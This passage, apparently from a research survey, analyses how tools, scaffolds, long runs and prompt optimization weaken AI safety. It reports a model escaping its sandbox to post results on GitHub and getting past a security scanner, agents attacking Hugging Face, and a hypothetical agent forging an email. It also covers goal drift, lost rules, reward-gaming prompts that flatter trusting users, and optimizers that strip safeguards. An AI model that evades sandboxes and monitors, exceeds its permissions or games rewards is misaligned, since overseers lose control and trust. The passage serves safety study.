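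The last row of the table suggests that a model is less likely to refuse once it has fetched a page for a harmful purpose. Fetching the page beforehand lowered the score in seven of the eight models. The difference between fetching and pasting is less consistent, since three models did slightly worse with pasted text than with a fetched page.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* also tested six closed models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61 points.

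A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found less harm from pages that are merely relevant. It gave five small open models Wikipedia articles that contained the answer to a harmful question, articles on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated articles. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the articles contained the answer. Articles on the same topic without the answer clearly increased harmful answers only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The increase was slight in Phi-4, and the other three models stayed near or below their usual rate.

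This may help explain the stronger result from Nawal and colleagues, because half of their open-weight models were also from the Qwen family. In their published results, warning pages raised the Qwen models' scores by about 0.7 points on average and the other four models' scores by about 0.2. So harmless documents can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

Models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* responded most safely when given unrelated articles. They often declined because the articles did not contain the information, without objecting to the request. A better search program would remove that obstacle, so the result is not good evidence of a safe disposition.

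*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could decide for themselves whether to search, whereas the model in the experiments above had little or no choice about what to read. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without tools and 68% with access to Wikipedia. With web search, it refused 55% in one agent framework and 82% in another. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%. In the model studied more closely, retrieving a single document was enough to reduce refusals, and roughly tripling search accuracy made little further difference. Answers to harmless prompts did not get worse.

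Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect hardly depends on what the agent retrieves. The results with unrelated pages are evidence against that, and Yu and colleagues never deliberately gave their agents such pages. Unlike the plain models, their agents also had instructions to search, fetch and summarize. These instructions may have shifted the models towards completing the task and away from judging it, as the researchers themselves suggest.

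### Agents for chemistry

Chemistry agents go back to 2023, when Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and Bran and colleagues gave a language model a set of chemistry tools. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested five more recent scientific harnesses with four GPT models. They sent 50 openly harmful chemistry requests to each model alone and then to the same model in each harness, three times per request.

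The first number in each table cell is the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of the three attempts. The second is the average percentage of explicit refusals.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 99 | 4 / 94 | 10 / 89 | 4 / 46 |
| CACTUS | 4 / 82 | 8 / 80 | 14 / 87 | 2 / 58 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 84 | 8 / 73 | 10 / 67 | 4 / 65 |
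| Biomni | 24 / 78 | 14 / 83 | 8 / 75 | 4 / 57 |
| STELLA | 2 / 95 | 4 / 87 | 8 / 67 | 2 / 43 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 19 | 50 / 39 | 28 / 25 | 4 / 9 |

These requests contained no jailbreak, so the comparison is a fair test of whether alignment training carries over to tool use. Refusals became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and harness. Harmful answers became more common in only 10, and in four of those the increase came from one or two requests.

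A model that doesn't refuse may still give an incomplete or useless answer. GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent refused only 9% of the time but rarely produced anything the judges considered harmful. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a protection as models improve.

There is no simple link between safety and scientific accuracy. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 68% in ChemToolAgent, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. ChemToolAgent made it a little more accurate and much less safe, STELLA made it more accurate without any change in harmful answers, and DrugAgent made it less accurate and less safe. The gain in ChemToolAgent is three questions, so it may be due to chance. The questions also test knowledge and reasoning rather than skill with tools.

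The expert tools may not have caused the harmful answers. Lee and colleagues switched off some components of STELLA and Biomni and attacked the agents with PAIR, which keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the model's replies. PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 54% against GPT-5.5 in STELLA. With STELLA's external tools off, it still succeeded on 52%. In Biomni, switching off the tools raised the success rate from 56% to 60%.

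The cause could therefore be the harness's instructions, its repeated model calls or the way it routes the work. Lee and colleagues do not claim to know which. They did not repeat this test with the plain requests, so DrugAgent's very high rates remain unexplained. Their judges were three versions of a GPT-5.5 prompt, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

The study does not settle the objection about unfamiliar domains either. All 50 requests openly asked for something harmful, so a model could refuse them without understanding the chemistry. A test of the objection would need requests whose danger only an expert or an expert tool could detect.

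### What to credit to the model

One way to separate the model's effect on safety from that of its tools is to keep the tools the same and change the model. With the same simulated robot arm, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 80% of episodes and the GPT models in at most 10%. With safe documents from the same search program, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the tools were the same, these differences come from the models. Alignment training probably explains much of them, but Gemma's apparent safety shows that differences in skill can produce similar results.

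Changing the system around the same model also makes a large difference, as GPT-5.2's results in STELLA and DrugAgent showed. Even the format of the tool list can matter. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but 3% as an agent. Rewriting the structured tool descriptions as plain text restored much of the internal signal associated with refusal. When Pan and colleagues added a separate safety check that used the plain-text descriptions, the average refusal rate across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

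*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports an even larger change. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of its harmful agent tasks until the researchers added a separate safety-reasoning step and made refusal one of the available actions. Both then refused more than 90%. The judgment that a task was harmful still came from the model, so training was partly responsible for the refusals, but the models did not act on that judgment until the scaffold gave them an explicit way to refuse.

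In the fridge example, the model is responsible for looking up the vessels and for what it does after reading the records. If the record had contained only a sample number, the model could not have identified the *Salmonella*, and the laboratory's database would be at fault. If the arm's software stopped the arm from placing cultures in that fridge, the software would keep the reagents safe whatever the model tried, but the attempt would still count against the model.

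Access rules matter most when the tool contains much more knowledge than the model. A model's refusals can't protect a laboratory from a dangerous result if the model doesn't detect the danger. If the tool can design molecules that the model can't assess, the laboratory needs a chemist to approve what the system makes.

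## Longer runs and larger computing budgets

A model can also become more capable without a new tool or scaffold when it is given more computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this test-time scaling. The extra computation allows more samples, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or tool calls. It took the best models in AISI's cybersecurity tests from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour ones.

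*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use a computing budget. In parallel scaling, the model writes many separate answers, and a vote or a check picks one. In sequential scaling, the model improves an answer in repeated passes. In internal scaling, it adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A long agent run is mostly sequential, since each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

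Operators often have good reason to let a struggling agent continue. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on long command-line tasks, and many runs kept making progress for a long time, including some that never fully succeeded. But a dishonest shortcut is most useful to an agent that is stuck. If the collections agent works for a week instead of an afternoon, more of its reminders will have gone unanswered, its instructions will be further back in its context (the text it can read at one time), and it will have more chances to forge the finance director's email.

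### Small risks over many steps

Suppose each step of a run has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one harmful step in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

A long run can be much more dangerous than a short one even if the model's disposition never changes. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 1% in a run of 10 steps, 10% in 100 steps and 63% in 1,000 steps. Short tests can easily miss this problem, since an evaluator who runs a hundred ten-step tests has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful step. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

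In practice, steps are not independent, because they share a prompt, a history and often the same temptation. If 99 runs in 100 contain nothing tempting, and every step in the remaining run has a 10% chance of being harmful, the average is still 0.1% per step. But only about 1% of the 1,000-step runs contain any harm, with about 100 harmful steps in each. Dependence can also increase the risk, because the agent may treat one slightly misleading reminder as a precedent and go further in the next.

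In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula without assuming independence. Suppose an agent that has not yet broken a rule has at least an ε chance of breaking one at each opportunity, whatever else has happened in the run. The chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is then at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, because the chance of getting past each opportunity without a violation is at most 1 − ε, and these chances multiply.

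The bound requires a minimum risk that applies in every run, so it doesn't cover the example above, in which most runs carry no risk. It also depends on the number of opportunities for a violation rather than the number of steps. If only five moments in a 1,000-step run offer a chance to forge the email, a 0.1% risk at each gives a total of about 0.5%. Even if the risk never reaches zero, a violation isn't certain to happen eventually. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves at every new opportunity, the total stays below 0.2% however long the run lasts.

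Running many copies of a model also creates more opportunities for misconduct, and selecting among their results can increase the share that involve it. Suppose 1% of attempts to collect a debt involve forgery and always succeed, while honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. About 17% of the successful attempts would then involve forgery, so a scaffold that keeps only successful attempts would select forgeries far more often than the model produces them.

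### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

A larger budget could also reduce the risk at each step by giving the model time to think. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made the models more resistant to various attacks, and in many cases, with important exceptions, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist attacks on the tasks they tested. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can benefit too.

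*SafeChain* (2025) tested reasoning models on harmful requests and jailbreaks, and found that a long chain of thought does not necessarily make them safer. Its tests used single English prompts, so they don't show how the models behave over many turns.

Differences in training may explain much of this disagreement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most from additional reasoning. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024, fits this account. It trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering, so the model has rules to apply when it reasons for longer. But because the method changes the model's weights, its benefits don't show that longer reasoning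 would make models without this training safer.

If this explanation also holds for ordinary agent work, more thinking would help the collections agent if it already connects the director's email with the frauds it learned to refuse. It would help much less if the agent treats the sender's name as just another field to fill in.

The effect of more computation also depends on the task. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as a resource such as model size or computation increases. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. It was partly inspired by earlier findings that larger models sometimes rely on misleading cues or imitate undesirable patterns. Lower accuracy isn't the same as worse conduct, but longer reasoning could presumably also lead a model to justify bad conduct.

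Wu and colleagues also found a reversal, in which more computation consistently made models less robust when their intermediate reasoning was accessible. One likely reason is that a longer chain of thought has more places where something harmful can appear, even if the final answer is safe. This matters for agents because many of their intermediate steps are actions. An agent that sends a forged email cannot take it back at a later step, whereas a chat model does no harm if it considers a forgery and then rejects it.

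### Instructions that recede

A model willing to follow a rule may still fail to apply it if it read the rule much earlier. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 tasks in areas such as email, finance and file management. In one, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, harmless conversation about unrelated topics, the user asks the agent to resume. The researchers either repeated the rule at that point or left it only in the earlier text, and they also ran both versions with a short history.

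The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
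| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, far fewer than the millions in a long agent run. In 11.5% of matched pairs, GPT-5.5 acted safely when the researchers repeated the rule but violated it when they did not. Most of these models seem disposed to follow the rule but fail to apply it unless it is repeated. A program that found the relevant rules and added them to the new request reduced Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate from 31.1% to 4.3%.

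A scaffold can also delete the rule, if the summary that replaces a long history records the agent's progress but leaves out what the agent must not do. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied this with five models in simulated office and technical work. The tasks were legitimate and could always be finished by permitted means. In one set of tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits, and in none when it kept them.

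These violations are weak evidence that a disposition had failed, because the agents could no longer see the limit they broke. Still, an agent with a strong habit of caution might ask before deleting somebody's messages, even without a rule against it. The models evidently weren't cautious enough to make up for the missing instructions.

Over a long run, a model may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Perhaps each incident number in the history reminds the model of the rule, whereas obeying a ban leaves nothing visible there. These were formatting rules, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke them, so the result may not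 extend to a ban on fraud.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's system prompt set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters.

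The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was lower emissions. A stronger prompt instructing the agent to ignore the competing goal reduced drift considerably.

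A harder version first gave the agent a temporary goal and later required it to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

To find out why drift occurred, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift was much lower in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose as these replies accumulated. The agents seem to copy patterns in their own past behavior, and text length seems to matter less. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most correlations were not statistically significant.

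Newer models drift less, at least if they start from a clean history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test and found almost no drift in any newer model they tried, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. The same problem may arise in real systems when a strong model continues work that a cheaper one began. For example, a collections agent that inherits a folder of misleading reminders may write another misleading one.

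Low drift isn't always good, though. Menon and colleagues also put models in charge of the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to place insured patients first. Messages and patient deaths then pressured the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, and the researchers counted this as success. But a model with humane values might reasonably have drifted, so the score measures obedience to a prompt rather than whether everything alignment training instilled has survived.

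In one experiment, values that probably came from training grew stronger relative to the instructions as the run went on. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, and the comments argued for the check, its violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy and security in some tests, but Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure. Some comments claimed to come from security reviewers or the legal department, so the agents may have been deferring to apparent authority as well as acting on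 their own values.

Much longer runs provide some reassurance that agents keep to their goals. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built computer games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and their scaffolds condensed the history several times. A language model reviewed samples of the work and judged whether each operation still served the task. It judged that 100% did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest projects, Kimi's lowest share came in the first quarter of the run, so there was no sign that drift built up steadily.

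Most of Kimi's lapses broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when the user had asked only for a plan. Without these, its figure rises to 99.3%. Similarly, agents in the summary experiment kept their objective but lost the limits on it. But building a game rarely offers a serious temptation to do harm, so remembering that task is weak evidence that an agent would also remain honest.

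### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the best-documented case from real use. An internal model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model on a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block external access, and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had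 already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner and wrote openly that it was doing so. OpenAI notes that monitors checking one action at a time can miss such behavior.

OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions better kept them aligned for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

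The model in the GitHub case had two conflicting sets of instructions, which explains why it might try to publish the results but not why it spent an hour getting around a restriction. Forgetting probably contributed to some failures, since memory training helped, but it can't explain the scanner case, where the model wrote down what it was circumventing. Persistence fits both cases better. Training for long tasks presumably rewards a model for trying again after a failure, and the model can then treat a security barrier as another failure to overcome.

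In another incident that summer, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, which also points more towards rewarded persistence than poor instructions.

The long-running model and the earlier models that gave up have different weights, so they may behave differently because of training rather than because a long run weakened the restraint the model started with. A better test would put the same barrier in front of the same model early in some runs and late in others. If the model stops at the barrier after ten minutes but looks for a way around it after ten hours, the long run has weakened its restraint. If it looks for a way around both times, the restraint was already missing when the run began.

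## Automated optimization of prompts and scaffolds

A developer can use computation to search for a better prompt or scaffold for an agent instead of letting the agent run for longer. A program can automate this by proposing variants, scoring them on a set of tasks, keeping the best and repeating. The search changes only the text and code around the model, so it counts as elicitation. If the best-scoring prompt also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the search will still keep that prompt unless refusals count towards the score.

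### DSPy, GEPA and AFlow

*DSPy* (2023) lets a programmer declare what each model call should receive and produce, and a compiler writes the prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite prompts after reading what went wrong. *AFlow* (2024) searches over whole workflows, which are programs that make several model calls.

| Step | DSPy | GEPA | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
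| Propose | Generates prompts, for example with solved examples from the model's own successful runs | Rewrites one prompt in the light of transcripts and feedback | Edits the workflow's code, using ready-made parts such as "review and revise" |
| Score | The programmer's metric | A small batch of tasks, then a validation set | Test runs of the workflow |
| Keep | The best-scoring version | Every version that beats its parent on the batch | A tree of versions, which guides the next edit |

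GEPA works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompts on the validation set.
2. Choose a parent from the versions found so far. A version that does best on many individual validation tasks is more likely to become a parent, even if its average is not the highest.
3. Run the parent on a small batch of other tasks, and collect the transcripts, the scores and any comments, such as error messages from a compiler.
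4. Show these to a language model, which rewrites one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If it beats its parent, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the version with the best average validation score.

In one case, GEPA turned a one-line prompt for writing a follow-up search query into a long set of instructions on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the question was about a wider region but the first search returned the population of a small parish, the model should search for the region.

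Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Its overall gain was 13%, against 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer. However, when Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt in *Reflection in the Dark*, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

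An automated scaffold search using AFlow, with up to 20 rounds, cost about $44 in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), so a small software firm could afford to optimize a released model's scaffold.

### Selection on a correlated trait

Suppose an optimizer is choosing between four prompts for the same model:

| Prompt | Task score | Harmful requests refused |
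|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 75% | 10% |
| D | 65% | 45% |

The average refusal rate is about 31%. An optimizer that uses only the task score selects C, and the refusal rate drops to 10%, although nobody was trying to reduce refusals.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this effect in general. Let z be each prompt's refusal rate, w the number of copies of it that the search keeps, and w̄ the average of w. If the search copies prompts without changing them, the average refusal rate changes by

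Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here the search keeps one copy of C and none of the others, so w̄ is 0.25. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, which is 2.5 − 0.25 × 31.25 ≈ −5.3. Dividing by 0.25 gives a change in average z of −21.25 points, from 31.25% to 10%.

Automated optimization uses the task score only to choose which prompts to keep. Refusals fall if the prompts it keeps tend to weaken them. This could easily happen if, for example, telling a model never to give up helps it with hard tasks and also discourages it from declining harmful ones. On other tasks, score and refusal rate might be uncorrelated or positively correlated. Even if they are uncorrelated, the single prompt with the highest score can by chance have a refusal rate far from the average.

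The full equation has a second term for changes between a parent and its copies. In prompt optimization, this term covers what the rewriting model adds or removes. A rewriter that regularly adds "always complete the task" could reduce refusals even if selection had no effect on them.

A simple remedy is to require a refusal rate of at least 30%. This rules out C, so the optimizer selects B, which lowers the task score by five points to 70%. The refusal rate is then exactly 30%, slightly below the original average, because the optimizer gives prompts no credit for exceeding the minimum.

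### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether optimizing a workflow for ordinary work makes it less safe. They ran AFlow for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and starting from a workflow that only asked the model for an answer. They then gave the first and the best-performing workflows the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen. They also tried adding a safety instruction to the optimized workflow.

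| Workflow | Refused | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After optimization | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After optimization, with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

Refusals fell from 58 requests to 9 under the optimized workflow, though nothing in it looked dangerous. The workflow had the model write three independent answers, then used an "ensemble" step to choose one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favor a more detailed but more harmful answer. In one case, it chose code that carried out the malicious behavior over code that only simulated it with printed messages. Preferring the more complete answer is sensible for ordinary programming problems.

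The model may have been just as likely to refuse in each call as before. If each of the three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the ensemble step discarded refusals whenever it had an alternative, the system would refuse only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% in the experiment. But attempts at the same request are rarely independent, especially at the low sampling temperature the researchers used, so changes to the prompts may also have contributed.

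This was one optimization run with one model, and another run might have produced a workflow without an ensemble step. The experiment is also a poor test of carry-over because the model refused barely a third of the requests before optimization. It does not show that better workflows generally refuse less, which would require refusal rates for the other candidate workflows as well as the selected one.

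In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies after each. Without these notes, the model refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, a much better baseline than in the earlier experiment. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, and unsafe outcomes rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9%.

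The agent collected advice rather than choosing between competing prompts, so this was not quite the same kind of search. But it shows more clearly than the AFlow result that alignment training can fail to carry over, because the model, with the same weights, almost always refused the same requests without the notes.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

The same kind of search can improve safety if the score includes it. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and combine scaffolds over 20 generations, starting from seven human designs. The search favoured scaffolds on the Pareto front, meaning that no similar scaffold did better on capability or safety without doing worse on the other. The safety test measured resistance to attack, using harmful questions reworded to get past a model's safeguards.

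Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each with a different capability benchmark. The table compares the overall winners with the best human design on each measure. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA.

| Capability benchmark | Capability, best human design | Capability, winner | Safety, winner | Helpfulness, winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
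| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

The safest human design scored 40.8% for safety. The winners improved on that score by about 111%, 107% and 21%, which gives the 79.4% average "uplift" the paper reports. The average gain was 32 percentage points.

Rosser and Foerster say that the search maintained or improved capability, but the table only partly supports this. The DROP winner scored 16 points below the best human design on reading comprehension. The MMLU winner was less helpful than any of the human designs, which all scored 85–87%. Only the GPQA winner did well on both capability and helpfulness, and it had by far the smallest gain in safety.

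One scaffold reached 95.2% for safety, but its helpfulness score was 43% lower. Some scaffolds had learned to say "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to anything outside their usual tasks. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds from the overall winners. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) builds a similar check into its search to reject apparent safety gains that come from completing fewer tasks.

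When Rosser and Foerster searched for capability alone, safety did not collapse as it had in the AFlow experiment. The resulting scaffolds scored 39–58% for safety, and the researchers found no strong pressure towards higher or lower safety. The difference may arise because a step that compares programs can treat a refusal to write malicious code as an incomplete answer, whereas multiple-choice questions give less advantage to scaffolds that refuse less.

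Optimizing for performance doesn't always make a system less safe. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests that developers can influence whether it does by adding safety tests to the benchmarks used to choose which version to keep. But an optimizer can overfit to its tests. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves scaffolds for several objectives at once. Rewriting the whole scaffold as one block lowered its combined score from 43.3 to 35.0, because the result overfit to the tasks used in the search. Evolving the parts separately raised the score to 58.3.

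### When the safety test sees no change

Testing every candidate for safety can still miss a problem if several written rules prevent the same harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent whose notes contained somebody else's login details and whose instructions included four safeguards against using them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either of two safeguards was enough on its own. One labelled each note with its owner, and the other told the agent to check login details in the notes against the user's own. Deleting one of these two therefore caused almost no visible harm while the other remained.

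The researchers ran 411 improvement loops in two simulated environments. Most loops repeatedly proposed deleting a safeguard, and a rule decided whether to accept each deletion. In the login environment, a rule that accepted any improvement on a batch of 40 tasks accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of random variation in the scores. Five of six loops under this rule ended with an agent that misused login details in more than 5% of harmful tests. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement accepted only 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops ended with such an agent.

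Statistical tests don't help if deleting a safeguard really improves performance. In the second environment, the agent had three steps to clean up server entries, and its safeguards used up some of those steps. DeepSeek completed 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Even with the significance test, 7 of 12 loops produced unsafe results.

Larger batches can make this worse because they allow the loops to detect smaller improvements. In a four-step version where one safeguard moderately reduced task performance, all six loops stayed safe with 20 tasks per batch, and all six became unsafe with 40.

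So and colleagues also ran GEPA three times on the login tasks, scoring only task success. GEPA kept the safeguards about login details word for word, but in two runs it also rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still never misused the details, but the weaker Qwen3-30B, in the same two scaffolds, misused them in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 in the original scaffold.

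These numbers are small, and Qwen3-30B could complete only about 5% of the harmless login tasks. In the deletion experiments, switching to stronger models caused little additional harm. The main risk is therefore that a company will optimize a scaffold with one model, then run it with a cheaper one without repeating the safety tests.

The safeguards in this study were instructions in the scaffold, so misuse after an instruction was deleted is weak evidence that the model has a bad disposition. The same was true when summaries left out an agent's limits. But if a developer relies on written rules to compensate for a weak disposition, an optimizer can remove that protection without changing the safety results.

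One remedy is to stop the optimizer from editing safety instructions. In the three-step environment, protecting only the most important safeguard kept all six loops safe and reduced task success by 5 points. A stricter rule, which required the agent to stay safe after the removal of any one remaining safeguard, also worked but reduced task success by 35 points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), in which an agent edits its own scaffold, recommends keeping safeguards entirely outside the part the agent can edit.

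### Whether optimized prompts reveal their shortcuts

A person can read an optimized prompt, which isn't possible with a change to a model's weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* examines whether such prompts openly describe dishonest shortcuts. The researchers ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for following it.
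- Users described mistaken or speculative ideas, and the model earned a reward for agreeing with those who had trusted its advice in the past.
- The model built chains of related words and criticised its own work, and admitting to flaws could lower its score.

A large majority of the optimized prompts that made the model exploit the flaw often also described the exploit. In the second setting, one prompt instructed the model to search its memory of the user, debunk the ideas of sceptical users and validate those of trusting ones. Models that learned similar shortcuts through reinforcement learning described them less consistently in their written reasoning.

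When the researchers then removed the instructions that described the exploit, the model generally exploited the flaw less and did better at the real task. A firm could do the same with the collections agent. If it optimized the agent's prompt for the number of invoices paid, the new prompt might include a line such as "write in the name of whoever the recipient answers fastest", which a reader could spot and delete.

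Reading the prompt doesn't reveal every shortcut, though. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so the prompt didn't need an instruction to omit it. If the collections agent already forges emails when it sees the clerk's message, its optimized prompt might not mention forgery either. In a few other cases, the model kept exploiting the flaw to some extent after the researchers removed the main description, because other lines indirectly encouraged it.

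Shortcuts can also come from a scaffold's structure. The AFlow workflow looked harmless because no instruction told the model to help with malware, but the problem was in how the workflow chose between answers. Some strategies may also be hard to express in words. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning.

### Whether the search changes dispositions

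None of these searches changes the weights, so the model would respond to any given input as it did before. If the firm restores the original prompt, the original refusal rate returns. The search finds inputs on which the model's existing dispositions are weak. A workflow can also discard refusals, which reduces how many reach the final output even if the model is just as likely to refuse in each call.

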